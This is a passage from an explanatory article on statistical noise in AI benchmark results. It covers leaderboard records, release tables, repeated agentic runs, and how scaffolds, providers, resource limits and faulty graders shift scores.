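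Picking the wrong winner may do little harm, though. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The weaker model came out ahead 43% of the time, but a reader who chose it would give up only half a percentage point. With a true gap of 10 percentage points, the weaker model would come out ahead less than once in 1,000 tries.

### Record claims

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflates the current leaders' score. They suggest that anyone claiming a record should lead by more than the estimated inflation.

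The 0.9 pp figure is only a rough yardstick. It applies to the leaders in one snapshot from February 2026, and earlier records were set against different models. The previous record was probably inflated too, so subtracting one record from the other cancels some of the luck. Most importantly, 0.9 pp is an average overstatement, not a margin of error, so a rise of 1.5 pp could still easily be noise. In the 500-task example at the start, a gap had to reach 2.8 pp to be significant.

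A proper test would compare each new record holder with the previous one, task by task. Even without those results, arithmetic shows that the smallest rises can't be statistically significant. One task is worth 0.2 pp, so a rise of 0.8 pp is a net gain of four tasks. At best, the new entry solved four tasks that the old one had failed, and failed none that the old one had solved. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so even this result would be far from significant. To reach significance, the new entry would need at least six such tasks, or a rise of 1.2 pp. At least seven of the 13 records in 2025 were therefore too small to show that the new entry was better than the one it replaced.

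The year's progress can still be real, because several small steps can add up to a clearly significant gap. Comparing the year's first record with its last would test whether they did.

### Release tables

Companies usually release a model with a table that compares it with its rivals on several benchmarks. Some of the leads in these tables are too wide for noise to matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, of 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead of 11.1 percentage points over Opus 4.8 would have a z of about 3.6 in an unpaired comparison even if the test had only 395 tasks, the number that Xu and colleagues could use in their analysis of the benchmark.

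A single row of a release table can contain both a clear winner and a statistical tie. The launch table for Claude Fable 5.1, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 pp per model for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of whether a model can carry out a scientific investigation. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and the runner-up, Claude Opus 5, scored 29.0%, a difference with a z of at least 3.7. Opus 5, Fable 5 (24.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (22.4%) are statistically tied, because even the 6.6 pp difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol has a z of no more than 1.3.

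With standard errors of that size, a lead must be about 10 to 12 pp to exceed statistical noise if the models' errors are independent. The approximation for paired results described earlier lowers this to about 7 to 9 pp. A lead of 1 pp in such a row would be almost no evidence of which model is better.

The more benchmarks a table includes, the more likely it is that at least one will show a statistically significant gap by chance. For two equally good models compared on 12 independent benchmarks, the probability is 46%. But two equal models would split 12 benchmarks 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, so a model that is slightly ahead on nearly every benchmark may well be better, even if no single lead is significant. That inference fails if the developer chose the benchmarks because its model did well on them, or if the test conditions favoured one model throughout.

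## Agentic benchmarks: repeated runs, scaffolds and test conditions

On an agentic benchmark, a model works through each task in many steps, such as reading files and running commands. An API provider delivers the model's output, a scaffold (often called a harness) turns it into actions, a computer carries them out, and a grader judges the result. Any of these can add random variation, which averages out over repeated runs, or a set-up effect that remains in the average.

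### How much repeated runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves, and with R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each pairing at the model's recommended temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) and at zero. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations produced 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a single run from that average.

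| Model | nano-agent | nano-agent, temperature 0 | R2E-Gym | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 pp apart, depending on the combination. Two single runs of the same model usually differ by less. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 pp, the difference is typically about 2 pp, and it exceeds 4 pp about one time in 20.

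Results varied between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word and every run should in theory be identical. The standard deviation was above 1.5 pp in three of the six combinations, and in none was it lower than at the recommended temperature. Rounding differences in parallel computation can change which word is most likely, and one changed word can lead an agent to take different actions. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words) about a problem in the web framework Django. In one run it then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

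Averaging five runs divides the standard deviation of a model's score by √5. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 pp, the 95% margin for the gap between two models falls from ±4.2 pp to ±1.9 pp. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each model needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 pp, and 36 runs for a gap of 1 pp.

These figures apply only to the same 500 tasks. As an estimate for similar tasks in general, DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% in R2E-Gym has a standard error of 2.1 pp after one run. Five runs reduce it to about 1.6 pp, but more runs can't reduce it below about 1.5 pp, which is the noise from sampling the tasks. Repeated runs also don't remove set-up effects, such as the 11 pp that DeepSWE-preview lost in nano-agent at temperature 0.

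Run-to-run variation shrinks as scores approach 100%. By September 2026, the best result in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* table was 97.0%, and at that level the standard error of one run on 500 tasks is at most 0.8 percentage points. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Variation is still a problem on harder tests. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0% to 68%, even though the testers reset the software before each run.

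### Prompts, APIs and providers

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI examined each stage of testing. It began with a simple case, GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that a model answers without tools. Four widely used testing programs word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not significant, and scores varied about as much with the same implementation. That noise could still hide a real effect of a few points. But developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs, so the choice of prompt probably matters little on this kind of test.

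The API can matter much more when a model works in many steps. MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored 87 on Tau2-Bench, the customer-service test, when the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, and 64 when it did not. (Epoch AI cites this 23 pp difference as a result on tau-bench, the earlier version of the test.) A widely used type of API could not return the reasoning, so the model kept losing its plan. The difference is a set-up effect because the same information is missing in every run. MiniMax published these figures in a post that recommended its own API, and it reported smaller gains, of 2.2 to 12.6 pp, on four other benchmarks.

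The same open model can also score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaged four runs, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests when they were busy, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the advertised maximum length. Through one provider, gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Providers had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, so a new model's first independent scores may be too low.

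Repeating a run helps with random provider errors, such as a busy server rejecting different questions each time, but not with systematic ones, such as a low cap on answer length that cuts off long answers in every run. Counting failed requests as wrong answers, rather than clearing the errors, can also change a model's result. Epoch AI counted them as wrong in this experiment after up to three retries, but it normally clears such errors before publishing a score.

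### How much the scaffold matters

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of the test set-up. Changing it moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are more likely percentage points than relative changes, but Epoch AI doesn't specify. Brand and Denain (2025) wrote in an earlier Epoch AI review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, that a good scaffold can add "up to 20%". Their examples were gains of 7.9 pp for Claude 3.7, 10.2 pp for GPT-4o and 24.6 pp for DeepSeek R1, or 13%, 44% and 75% in relative terms.

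The scaffold can also change the gap between two models. In the table above, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 pp in nano-agent at the recommended temperatures, but by only 0.5 pp in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 pp lower there than in nano-agent, possibly in part because R2E-Gym allows 100 tool calls per task and nano-agent allows 500.

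Other studies found much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 pp between scaffolds. Only the largest difference was significant, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out effects of several points. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena tested seven models in three scaffolds and found that success rates barely changed. Cost in that study varied much more, by up to five times. Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens used per solved task.

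Time limits help explain why the choice of scaffold sometimes has a large effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and a basic scaffold from the benchmark's developers, Terminus 2. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 pp higher in Codex. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the usual time, most of that gap closed, and a 30 pp gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 pp. The models could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus 2, but they needed longer. A slow scaffold may therefore lower scores much more on a benchmark with tight time limits than on one with generous limits.

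### Memory limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

In early 2026, Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard because the two testing systems differed in how strictly they enforced limits on computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest stopped any attempt that exceeded the resources in the task's specification, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

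Up to about three times the specified amount, the extra resources mainly absorbed brief spikes in memory use. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was within noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 percentage points because agents could now complete approaches that needed more memory.

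On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large data-analysis packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Running every model on the same hardware can therefore still favour some models over others.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. With five times the memory, scores across 227 problems were 1.54 pp higher. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads below 3 pp until they know that the test conditions matched. Even under matched conditions, a 3 pp lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would usually fall within the sampling noise from its 89 tasks. Anthropic also noticed, but didn't measure, variation in success rates with the time of day, probably because the API slowed down when it was busy. Running the test on several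 days would average out this variation.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, adopted Anthropic's method. Its team ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose resource limits that didn't affect the final results. The team also set an eight-hour time limit for every task, which the leading models rarely or never reach. It fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Two of the eight were too easy to separate the latest models, and two had public solutions.

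The new version also has rules for reusing old results. Changes to the tasks or resources require new runs, changes to the grader require regrading the old runs, and changes to the documentation require neither. Some set-up effects remain, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached its time or output limit and the team hadn't turned on the setting that allows longer outputs. The leaderboard's margins of about ±3 pp reflect only run-to-run variation, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, so they leave out the sampling noise from using only 66 tasks.

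### Faulty tasks and graders

The last step is grading, where mistakes can affect every run. Dong (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified. Some benchmarks use another AI model to grade solutions, which can add random variation. Senior SWE-Bench now uses a panel of AI judges to reduce this variation and runs three trials per model (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*).

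Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and released the repaired set as version 2.1. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the grader, so a correct solution could fail. Twelve depended on software or web pages that had changed since release, and eight had problems with resources or the environment (some tasks had more than one fault). The success rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old grader had accepted wrong answers.

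The researchers then tested 19 agents, each a model paired with a scaffold, on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order barely changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Resampling the tasks gave a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979.

That result supports the broad order of the agents more than the order of close competitors. The 19 agents ranged from weak to strong, and a correlation across such a wide range can stay high even when close competitors swap places. Some agents moved by up to three ranks. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, gained the most and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them mainly helped agents that could solve hard tasks.

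### Why scores from different sources are hard to compare

A flawed test can still rank models correctly because much of the error is common to all of them. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 56% on a faulty version of a test, and repairing it raises both scores by 8 pp. A still leads by 4 pp, but comparing A's old score with B's new one would wrongly put B ahead by 4 pp.

Shared test conditions preserve the models' ranking only if they affect the models about equally. The memory limit in Anthropic's experiment affected models unequally because it penalized those that install large packages. A comparison on the same hardware is still easier to interpret than one in which the hardware also differs.

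Even one organization's scores may not be comparable over time. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits in its SWE-bench Verified tests and reran key models. Scores improved "significantly", according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which gives no average increase. Its default chart now shows only results from the new version. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The missing tasks probably matter much less than the upgrade. Leaving out the 16 tasks Epoch AI omits would change GPT-5 mini's score on another SWE-bench leaderboard by only 0.1 pp.

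Scores from different organizations can agree when the conditions match. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 when it used Codex. The model scored lower in a scaffold that offered only a command line.

### One standard scaffold or each model's best

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and leading products, such as Claude Code, for finding out what the best systems can do. The choice of scaffold can change which model ranks first. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.1%. When both models used Terminus 2, Fable 5 led by 80.4% to 78.2%. Both gaps are within noise, so neither ranking shows that one model is better.

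Using the same scaffold for every model removes one difference between the tests, but it may still favor some models. Developers train their models to work well with particular tools, and a model may do badly with unfamiliar ones that its users would never choose. Using each model's best scaffold avoids that problem, but then part of a model's lead may come from its scaffold. Adjusting a scaffold to each model also risks tuning it to the benchmark.

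Choosing the best scaffold after seeing the scores can also introduce the winner's curse. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* leaderboard lists only the highest-scoring scaffold for each model, which favours models submitted with many scaffolds. Choosing the scaffold before the test avoids this advantage. For someone who already knows which coding tool they will use, the most relevant comparison is between models running in that tool with the same time and memory limits.
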